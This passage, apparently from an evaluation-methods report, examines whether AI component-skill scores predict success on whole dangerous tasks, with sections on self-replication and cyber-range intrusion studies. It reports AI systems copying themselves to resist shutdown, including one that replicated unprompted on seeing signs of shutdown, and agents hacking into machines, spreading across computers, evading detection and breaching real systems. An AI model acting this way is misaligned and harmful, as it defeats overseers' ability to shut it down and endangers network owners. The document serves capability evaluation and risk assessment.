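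Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between these estimates and the real success rates, and they argue that no formula could convert one into the other. Adding enough trivial turns to an easy task lowers its estimate to that of a hard task, so two tasks with the same estimate can have very different success rates. The amount of expert help an agent needs may still be a useful sign of progress, but the probability of success calculated from it is far too low.

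### Time horizons and half-lives

Evaluators can also ignore the individual steps and consider only the task's length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues at METR, 2025) timed people on a set of tasks and worked out the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, called the model's 50% time horizon. Length is measured by the time a person needs, which may be much longer than the model takes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

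Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so these figures are long out of date. METR has since reported that the abilities AI research requires are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A horizon gives one point on a curve. To predict success at other lengths, one needs the shape of the curve, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. On this model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of work, again measured in human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. The model amounts to the product rule with every minute as a step. If h is the 50% horizon, then for a task of length t

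P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

so h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which takes 50% down to 25%. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that comes to 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to the measured 15, given the noise in the data.

If the half-life model held, an agent with a 24-hour half-life would complete a 40-hour task about 31% of the time and would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 21 minutes or less. Success rates would rise quickly, however, because each doubling of the half-life replaces a success rate with its square root. An agent that completes a chain 3% of the time would reach about 17% after one doubling and 42% after two. At the pace Kwa and colleagues measured, one doubling every seven months, two doublings would take 14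 months.

Ord presented the constant hazard rate as a rough fit to one set of tasks, and there is now evidence against a constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord concluded in 2026 that hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on. Zhao also cites Hamilton (2026), who fitted curves with an extra shape parameter, where 1 means a constant hazard rate and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

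At four times the 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts 6% success, while Hamilton's range gives about 9% to 20%. An evaluator who assumed a constant hazard rate would therefore underestimate the chance of success on tasks much longer than those a model usually completes.

The curve could fall even if agents do not become more reliable as they go along. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. The average success rate is 50% at one hour and 41% at two hours, where a half-life of one hour predicts 25%. The hazard rate appears to fall, yet it is constant within each kind of task. Ord noted this possibility in 2025. Zhao proves the stronger result that no horizon curve of the usual kinds can rule out a hazard rate that rises within a task.

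Repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks matter a lot. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that when METR ran a model several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore often means that the model succeeds reliably on about half the tasks and almost never on the rest. For a dangerous activity, it matters which group the activity belongs to, and an average over other tasks of the same length doesn't show this.

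Zhao also tested directly whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open models, each model did worse on the same first steps when the task had twice as many steps in total. The longer lists that the models had to work with accounted for most of the effect on one model and about half on the other. The task was artificial, but the result counts against multiplying component scores, because a step that a model performs well alone may be harder as part of a longer task.

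### What happens in ordinary agent work

Researchers can compare performance on parts and whole tasks more safely with ordinary work than with dangerous work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents and found that competence at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on complete tasks. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how large the gap between sub-skill competence and full-task success can be.

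*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital records system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. It tests agents on 135 administrative tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment, with an average of about 13 subtasks each. With guidance on using the websites and a structured description of each page, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of tasks. In FACET, each task has about 23 automatic checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 89.4% of the checks, but 20.9% of its runs passed every check for the task.

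The table compares these results with the product rule. It includes two agents from HealthAdminBench that worked from screenshots with their developers' own computer-use tools.

| Source | Agent | Parts passed | Product rule | Whole tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, structured pages | 89.7% | 25% | 51.9% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, screenshots | 78.4% | 5% | 36.3% |
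| Bedi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, screenshots | 82.8% | 9% | 26.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.4% | 8% | 20.9% |

The product-rule figures are somewhat too low because they are calculated as if every task had the average number of parts. But the measured rates are at least twice as high in every row, probably mainly because failures cluster in the same tasks. In the first row, about 175 failed subtasks fell within about 65 tasks, or nearly three per failed task. A single mistake can cause several failures, as Shi and colleagues note about their own checks.

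The product rule could also overestimate success on the whole task if the parts were tested separately. Both benchmarks scored the parts during complete runs, so the scores already reflect the difficulty of joining steps together. Bedi and colleagues read through the runs and found that agents lost information they had collected earlier, avoided file transfers, and rarely went back when a later form required something they had not looked up. Tests of each step from a clean start would have missed most of these problems and would probably have produced higher scores for the parts. Multiplying those scores could give a result that was too high or too low, depending on whether the difficulty of joining steps lowered the success rate of the whole task more than the clustering of failures raised it.

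Strict scoring also counts near misses as failures. More than half of the failed runs in FACET missed only one or two checks, often after the agent had completed the main work. An insurer may reject a form over one wrong code, but an intruder can break into a network and leave a minor objective unfinished. A test that requires every part to be right will therefore understate the danger of harmful activities that tolerate small errors.

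Component scores can rank agents in the wrong order for whole tasks. Of the two agents that worked from screenshots, GPT-5.4 passed more subtasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed more whole tasks.

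## What happened when AI systems were tested on complete self-replication?

Self-replication is one of the few dangerous activities for which researchers have tested both the component tasks and what they call the complete task. In early 2025, the two kinds of test seemed to contradict each other. Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0 on sub-tasks of replication in April 2024, and OpenAI had tested o1 in December 2024 and o3-mini in February 2025. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai write in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that both companies reported their models could do only a few of the key sub-tasks and posed minimal risk. The Fudan team then gave 32 AI systems a complete replication task, and 11 succeeded.

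The 11 systems all ran on openly available models, and even the best of these models ranked well below o1 on many public leaderboards. If weaker models could do the whole task, the tests of its parts had apparently missed a capability that already existed.

### The Fudan experiment

Pan and colleagues define self-replication as an AI system autonomously creating "a running, separated copy of itself", with the same functions, on a device it can access. The copy must include both the model and its scaffold, and must keep working if someone switches off the original. That last condition excludes closed models such as o1, because a copied agent would still depend on OpenAI's servers.

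The task had four milestones:

1. Pass an authentication check to gain access to the target machine.
2. Transfer the model's weights and the scaffold's code.
3. Install the model on the target and start it.
4. Start the scaffold there, so that the copy can take instructions.

Each system had ten trials, with a time limit of two hours for models above 30 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size) and 40 minutes for smaller ones. The researchers told the system to replicate but not how. They also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the model and scaffold were running on the target at the end and the copy answered a greeting.

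Success rates tended to rise with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. But one 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded in 30% of its trials, and a 32-billion-parameter one reached 70%, the same as a Mistral model nearly four times as large. Success rates also correlated with scores on LiveBench, a public test of general ability (r = 0.69), and no system whose model scored below 39 succeeded.

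Each system had only ten trials, so chance could account for much of the difference between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Seven successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 35% to 93%, and three out of ten with a rate from 7% to 65%. A system that replicates in one attempt out of ten would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 systems with no successes could probably replicate too. By the study's own definition, the count of 11 systems out of 32 is more likely to be too low than too high.

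Pan and colleagues also tried harder variants and reported at least one success in each. In one, the target machine had a restricted network and too little disk space. In another, they instructed the system to avoid being shut down. In a third, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. These cases show that such behaviour can happen, but give little idea how often.

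An earlier Fudan paper tested only two models, which succeeded 50% and 90% of the time. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* criticised the paper's statistical gaps but suggested that controlled experiments on models of varying ability could be a rich source of data. The larger study is closer to such an experiment, although it ran only ten trials per system.

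### Where the Fudan task began and ended

Pan and colleagues built an authentication service to resemble a cloud provider's and included the login credentials in the instruction that started each trial. When a system logged in, the service gave it a container (an isolated compartment on a computer) with a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model. The original and the copy were on the same physical server. No system had to open an account, prove an identity, earn or spend money, or get past a defence.

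The task also ended early. A copy had to answer one greeting, not run for a week, stay hidden, or make another copy.

AISI's definition is much wider, since it also covers persistence and obtaining resources. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built RepliBench, concluded in 2025 that frontier models posed no credible threat of self-replication. This is compatible with the Fudan result, because the Fudan task left out most of the components on which those models did worst. The models had trouble making copies run reliably, but that would have mattered less in the Fudan task, since a copy that crashed after an hour would still have passed.

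The disagreement with OpenAI and Google DeepMind is harder to explain. Pan and colleagues attribute it to weak elicitation by the companies, and complain that the companies published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to check. Their own scaffold required the model to plan three steps ahead and to state what it had learned and what it still lacked.

The tasks also differed. According to Pan and colleagues' comparison of the tests, models had to deal with Google's cloud platform to gain access in DeepMind's suite and a bitcoin wallet in OpenAI's, while the Fudan systems had a local service and a working passkey. The companies' models may have failed at this step, which the Fudan systems hardly faced. But the later steps look easier in the companies' suites, where models had to install a small model made by someone else. OpenAI's suite did not require the model to transfer a scaffold.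 If o1 failed at those later steps, the cause was probably poor elicitation.

Settling the matter would require testing one model, in one scaffold, on both sets of tasks. No model in the early 2025 comparison was tested this way. The Fudan test could not be run on the companies' models because their weights were closed, and the companies' tests had not been run on the open models used in the Fudan test. The results therefore cast doubt on the companies' judgement but do not refute it.

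### Breaking in instead of being let in

A year later, the US group Palisade Research started its agents at an earlier stage, without credentials for the target machine (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each agent had to find a security flaw, use it to get in, transfer the files and start a working copy. The researchers had planted four kinds of flaw. They told the agents which machines to attack, but not what the flaws were.

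*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, Qwen models copied themselves. In the other, Claude and GPT models, whose weights are not public, had to install a Qwen model instead.

| Agent's model | What it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
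| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |

The improvement within each company's models took about a year. Model size again predicted performance poorly, since the newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did better than the older one with 122 billion.

Air and colleagues also let the copies replicate in turn. From a single prompt, the smaller Qwen model spread through a chain of four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three stages, with the last copy still working. This is stronger evidence than a copy that answers a greeting, because copies repeated what the original had done. But it is only one chain, and if each stage had one try and an independent 33% chance of success, three in a row would happen about 4% of the time.

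But how far a replicator could spread depends on whether each copy makes, on average, at least one more, so the product rule is the wrong way to judge it. A copy that fails against one machine can try another, whereas failing at one step of a break-in may end the whole attempt. At a success rate of 33%, each copy needs about three targets to produce one more on average, and at 6% it needs about 17. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring for replication than for most activities, provided that suitable targets are plentiful and failed attempts don't lead to the copy's removal.

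There may not be many suitable targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator, also from Palisade, in which Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Starting from one copy, the number would double about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of machines as weakly defended as those in the experiment, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit. In reality, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful graphics processors by itself, and strong defences would stop most attempts.

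In the runs behind the 81% figure, Claude Opus 4.6 copied a Qwen model rather than itself, so the next attack would have come from that model, which is much less successful. To replicate fully, Opus 4.6 would first need to obtain its own weights, and the experiment did not test whether it could.

Outside experts doubted that the result meant much for the near future. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes what the agents did as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls it "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next). The weights were about 119 gigabytes, so moving them around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Watkins thinks models as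 large as Anthropic's Mythos need too much computing power to feasibly replicate at present. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

The objection about size and detection is serious because the test had no defenders watching for such traffic. The objection that the steps were ordinary is weaker, since nearly every step of replication is ordinary and the difficulty is in doing them all in order. The researchers explicitly told the agents to replicate, but that matters little for a capability test.

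### Anthropic's eight machines

In Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study, models of up to 30 billion parameters completed many steps of self-replication but made mistakes when joining them. To test the full sequence, the researchers used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device. They put an agent on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each.

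Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the sequence. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. With so few trials, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

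Zhou and Freeman were open about how much they had simplified their tests. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records that the imitation devices accepted connections without a login, which is why Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success. The model directing the process ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The agent installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that the tests removed some security steps.

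GLM-5.2 did not replicate by the Fudan definition, because the copies lacked the original model's ability and switching off one server would have stopped the spread. The dependence on that server was due more to the experiment's design than to any fundamental limit. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere that runs its model on the machines it takes over.

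In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model on household hardware by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. 量子位 notes that the researchers set this up by hand. No agent spread across real TV boxes, and no model running on TV boxes directed an agent. For household devices, the study therefore tested only separate components of self-replication, and the hard part, combining them, has not been demonstrated.

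One of its results shows how component tests can underestimate an AI system's ability to replicate itself. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 45% of the time at getting another model running on unfamiliar hardware. When it failed, the researchers started a new agent with the notes the previous one had left, and the success rate in later generations was between 61% and 84%. A component test that starts every attempt from a clean environment would record 45%. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, because the small model did not ask useful questions.

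Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the targets required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

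Kurtzer is right about hacking and, on the strict definition, about self-replication. But "engineered to succeed" does not fit the smaller models, which had the same easy access and still failed. The experiment therefore measured the ability to carry a long installation job from machine to machine without losing track of it. It provides little evidence of how often an agent would break into a secured machine.

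The study's best-known claim, that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices, depends on a forecast. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate, and it would mean matching GLM-5.2 only on the simplified test.

### Three different wholes

The studies differ at both ends of the task, and each demanded something that another supplied.

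| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the system had to do | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Credentials, a suitable machine, the system's own weights | Log in, transfer itself, start a copy that answers | Money, identity checks, defences, lasting persistence, further copies |
| Air and colleagues | Named targets with planted flaws and suitable hardware; Qwen's weights | Break in, transfer a model, start a working copy; in some runs, continue the chain | Finding targets, active defenders, theft of closed weights, lasting persistence |
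| Zhou and Freeman | A network of machines with no login; a separate server for the directing model | Find the other machines, set up a model on each, continue from there | Breaking in, copying the directing model, real devices, lasting persistence |

None of them asked the system to earn money, and none tested whether copies could survive for long while people tried to remove them.

In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) count a model as replicating only if its copies persist and it can make them in different computing environments. They grade replication and persistence on separate scales, so they can describe a model that copies itself easily but can't make the copies persist. This seems better than a single yes or no, since the Fudan systems would have received a grade for replication but none for persistence.

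*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) starts its test earlier, before the agent has decided to replicate. Its agents receive ordinary operational jobs, such as keeping a service running under heavy load, and one milestone is forming the intention to make a copy. The result therefore depends on propensity as well as ability. An agent that could replicate but saw no reason to would stop at this milestone, so a failure there would be weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

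### Were the component scores late, early or right?

If replication means starting with access to a machine and ending with a running copy, the companies' component tests were late. Pan and colleagues think models may have had this ability since June 2024, eight months before OpenAI assessed o3-mini. If the stronger closed models could do at least as much as the open ones, an evaluator who thought failure on the sub-tasks ruled out replication would have missed it.

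If the task starts outside a weakly defended machine, component scores rose before models could reliably complete it. In April 2025, the best model did well on most of RepliBench's task families. Claude Opus 4, released the following month, succeeded in 6% of attempts on Palisade's test, and it took about another year for a model to reach 81%. Anyone who treated the rising component scores as a warning would have had about a year to prepare.

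The same suite could also have given false reassurance, because the models failed its identity check. Breaking into computers is another way around that check, so the overall trend in the scores was a better guide than that single failure.

In Zhou and Freeman's sequence, the result depended on the size of the model. Models of up to 30 billion parameters passed many of the component tasks but failed the full sequence, so concluding from the components alone that they could replicate would have been a false alarm in October 2026. If the forecast is right, that conclusion would have been wrong for only a few months.

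Under AISI's wider definition, none of the three studies can show whether the high component scores are an early warning or come from models that would fail as soon as they had to pay for a server and hide from its owner. A rule that set "self-replication" as its threshold without defining it would leave the same uncertainty. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had crossed that threshold by early 2025 under Fudan's definition, but under AISI's definition even Claude Opus 4.6's score of 81% would not show that it had.

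## What happened when AI systems were tested on complete cyber intrusions?

The self-replication results of early 2025 were hard to compare because nobody had run the same model on both the component tasks and the full task. Cyber intrusion allows a better comparison because AISI has tested a series of models both on separate security skills and on a simulated break-in, from first exploring a network to fully controlling it.

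AISI tests separate skills with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model exploits a weakness to reach hidden text. One of these skills is reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's trends report, the hardest typically require more than ten years of experience.

A model working on such a puzzle can assume that the system in front of it has a flaw, while an intruder has to find out which of many machines are worth attacking and how one leads to the next. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* contrasts its expert-level puzzles with real attacks, which chain dozens of steps across several machines and can take human professionals weeks. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out such chains. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network,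 and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

### Puzzle scores and range scores

No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. In the same report, AISI said the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a cyber range called The Last Ones. It was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

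AISI first reported on GPT-5.5 between April 28 and May 5, 2026, and described it as the second model to finish one of the ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on May 13, reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts. It also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. Shah (2026) noted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that only a month had passed since Mythos launched. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Mythos 5, includes AISI's results from June.

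| Date of report | Model | Separate tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 16 steps on average, never finished | Never finished |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 73% on expert-level tasks | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 | Never finished |
| May 13, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 100% on five of the six longest tasks | Finished 3 of 10 | Never finished |
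| May 13, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100% on all six of the longest tasks | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, early versions | Similar to Mythos Preview | Finished 6 of 10 | Never finished |

Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so the rise from three completions to six could be due to chance. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time.

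The average number of steps does not show how much the runs varied. In April, Mythos Preview's three complete runs accounted for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average.

Partial progress was also a poor guide to completion. If Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to fail at every step, an average of 16 steps would imply that it finished about 22% of its runs. It finished none of its ten runs. That could happen by chance about 9% of the time, but it is more likely that a few steps were unusually hard. A model that cannot get past one of those steps can still complete many steps on average while almost never finishing.

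### How much warning did the puzzles give?

The first success on an expert-level puzzle came no earlier than April 2025, and AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones in April 2026. Anyone who treated the first success as a warning sign would therefore have had at most about a year's notice.

This is a single observation, and it depends heavily on where the warning threshold is set. A cautious evaluator might have waited until a model could solve most expert-level puzzles before raising an alarm. A threshold of 70% could have given no advance warning, because the score of 73% and the first complete intrusion came from the same model in the same report.

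The lag also depends on the end point and the computing budget. For Cooling Tower, it was about 13 months. For a third range with some basic defences, it was more than 14 months by June 2026 and still growing, because no model had finished the range. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a smaller token budget would have measured a longer lag.

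Even a well-measured lag might not hold, because the pace of progress has changed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, a one-year lag between puzzles and ranges is about two and a half doublings. If the lag stays at two and a half doublings but each doubling takes only three months, puzzle results would give less than eight months' warning next time.

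The self-replication tests also suggested a warning of about a year, but they add little independent evidence. Both lags cover the same period and include some of the same companies' models, and both activities involve breaking into computers.

Governments that want to act before such abilities spread must also consider open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after publication. AISI found that the leading open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise put GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. If that gap persists, governments will have perhaps half a year after a closed model first completes an intrusion before an open model can do the same.

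### Near-perfect scores on long tasks

AISI also uses its separate tasks to estimate 80% time horizons for cyber work, much as METR does for software. More than a third of the task lengths come from timing experts, and the rest are estimates. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

The estimated doubling time does not depend much on any one model. Leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview changes the estimate from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate set of software tasks.

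By May 2026, however, AISI could no longer use the test to tell at what task length the best models would start to fail. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

On The Last Ones, the same two models finished between 30% and 60% of their runs. This cyber range is longer, at 20 hours, but length alone does not explain the difference. If a model succeeds on 95% of 12-hour tasks and its chance of failing stays constant for each further hour, it should succeed on about 92% of 20-hour tasks. The range runs also had up to 40 times the token limit. The intrusion itself was harder than a long puzzle, most likely because the models had to work across many machines and use what they had found in earlier steps. However, the sample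 of long tasks is small, at six, and those tasks may happen to suit these models.

Both models could carry out the whole simulated intrusion, but much less reliably than their puzzle scores suggested. A reader who knew only those scores would have been right to be concerned about the capability, but would have wrongly expected the models to finish the range nearly every time.

The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of challenges. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 single-objective tasks at least once. It solved 7 of 11 multi-stage scenarios, with an average success rate of 28% across attempts. It solved 19 of 197 challenges in the third set, which asks a model to compromise real, current software and devices with no planted flaws.

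Scores were lower on the scenarios than on the single tasks because the model has to carry an attack through many stages. The challenges on real products each have one fixed objective, but scores fell there too because nobody has prepared a way in and the products keep their normal defences. Irregular concluded that the model was still unreliable at carrying out many types of cyber operation from end to end.

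### Similar on one step, far apart on the next

Models with similar scores at an early step can differ widely at a later one. In one test in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, models had to reproduce a known software flaw from a description of it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1% of the time and Mythos Preview 83.1%. In another test, models started from crashes in the Firefox browser and had to produce a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%.

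Opus 4.8 often got partway to an exploit but rarely completed it. An evaluator who measured only how well the models reproduced flaws would have rated the two nearly equal and missed an eightfold difference in completing exploits, which matters more to an attacker. But the test left out some of Firefox's usual protections, so neither figure is a success rate against the browser people use.

CAISI's figures suggest that capture-the-flag scores can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of 285 capture-the-flag problems, and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The capture-the-flag difference is small enough to be chance, unlike the ExploitBench difference. Mythos Preview also did better on AISI's ranges, so in this case ExploitBench, which tests a longer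 process, was the better guide to range performance.

### Stuck before the specialised part

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower test because it got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office computing. AISI warned that this failure did not prove the model was unable to attack industrial equipment, since it had reached the industrial part too rarely, if at all, to show what it could do there.

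A month later, the newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts. Anyone who had taken the April result as evidence that the model lacked industrial skills would have had to reverse that judgement, although the change may partly reflect improvements in the model and not just a mistaken reading of the earlier result.

If a model gets stuck early in a test on a full cyber range, its failure is weaker evidence that it lacks dangerous capabilities, since improving at one ordinary step may reveal that it can already do the rest. A test that starts the model at the industrial section could show whether it can complete that section.

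Mythos 5 got further into the specialised part, completing two of the seven industrial milestones. AISI drew no strong conclusion from this about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. Mythos 5 scored about the same on separate tasks and on The Last Ones as Mythos Preview, which had finished Cooling Tower. Scores on separate tasks and success at one complete intrusion were therefore not enough to predict success at another intrusion.

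### What the ranges make easier

AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. Each qualification in this conclusion reflects something the ranges leave out.

The agent starts inside the network with a given objective, so it does not have to choose a victim or break in. The networks are small, and AISI builds in common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The range records detections, but there are no defenders to act on them, and setting off alarms does not affect an agent's score.

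The ranges may considerably overstate the models' abilities because they don't penalize activity that defenders would notice. On Irregular's single-objective tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% on attacking simulated networks and 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 56% on avoiding detection. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same pattern. The ranges are therefore least demanding in the area where these two models are weakest. If detection ended an intrusion, a model's success rate could not exceed the rate at which it avoided detection.

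Some real organisations would not notice an AI agent attacking their systems. In July 2026, AISI used AI agents to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the original. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. The test covered only one product in one organisation, but it suggests that an undefended cyber range is a fair model of some targets.

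### Ranges with defences

AISI's next range, "Doing Life", resembles The Last Ones but adds some basic protections: every machine runs antivirus software, older and less secure communication protocols are disabled, and network traffic is cryptographically signed to prevent tampering. By June 2026, no model had completed the range, and the furthest any had reached was step 21 of 23.

The protections kept every model from finishing the attack, including one that finished the less protected range six times out of ten, but the models still got through nine-tenths of it. An intruder who gets that far has probably already done serious damage, so a score based on completion alone would understate the danger. AISI took the result as further evidence that models can work their way through a small network with baseline protections when no one is actively defending it.

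*AgentCyberRange* (2026) also reports some success against defences. It presents an open set of ranges on which frontier systems completed "a non-trivial fraction" of realistic tasks, including moving through company-like networks and altering their attack code to get past a machine's defences.

OpenAI's assessments of its own models changed over eight weeks in the summer of 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. On September 3, the *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level.

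A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or plan and execute new kinds of attack from start to finish. It can therefore reach that level without having completed an intrusion. At release, OpenAI described Astra as able to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. That description fits the first condition, which covers a very advanced component of an intrusion rather than a complete one.

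Independent tests also showed that Astra was a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real products (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored close to the maximum in two of Irregular's three areas of single-objective tasks, so scores in those areas could not rise much further.

One of the main objections to AISI's earlier ranges was that AISI had planted ways in. GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's Zero Energy network answers that objection, because AISI planted none there. But like the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no defenders, so none of AISI's published range results discussed here shows how a model would fare against people who notice an intrusion and respond.

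For some new models, the main published evidence has shifted back towards tests of component tasks. The cyber capability chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, covers four tests of finding and exploiting flaws but no tests on a cyber range.

### Agents that reached real systems

Several incidents in 2026 involved real targets that, unlike the ranges, nobody had prepared. In July, for example, models compromised Hugging Face without anyone having placed them inside its network. OpenAI had reported in a July 9 card that its GPT-5.6 models could not complete attacks on well-defended targets, and it disclosed the breach 12 days later. The card gave readers little reason to expect such a breach, although the two statements do not necessarily conflict, because many real systems are not well defended and other models may have been involved.

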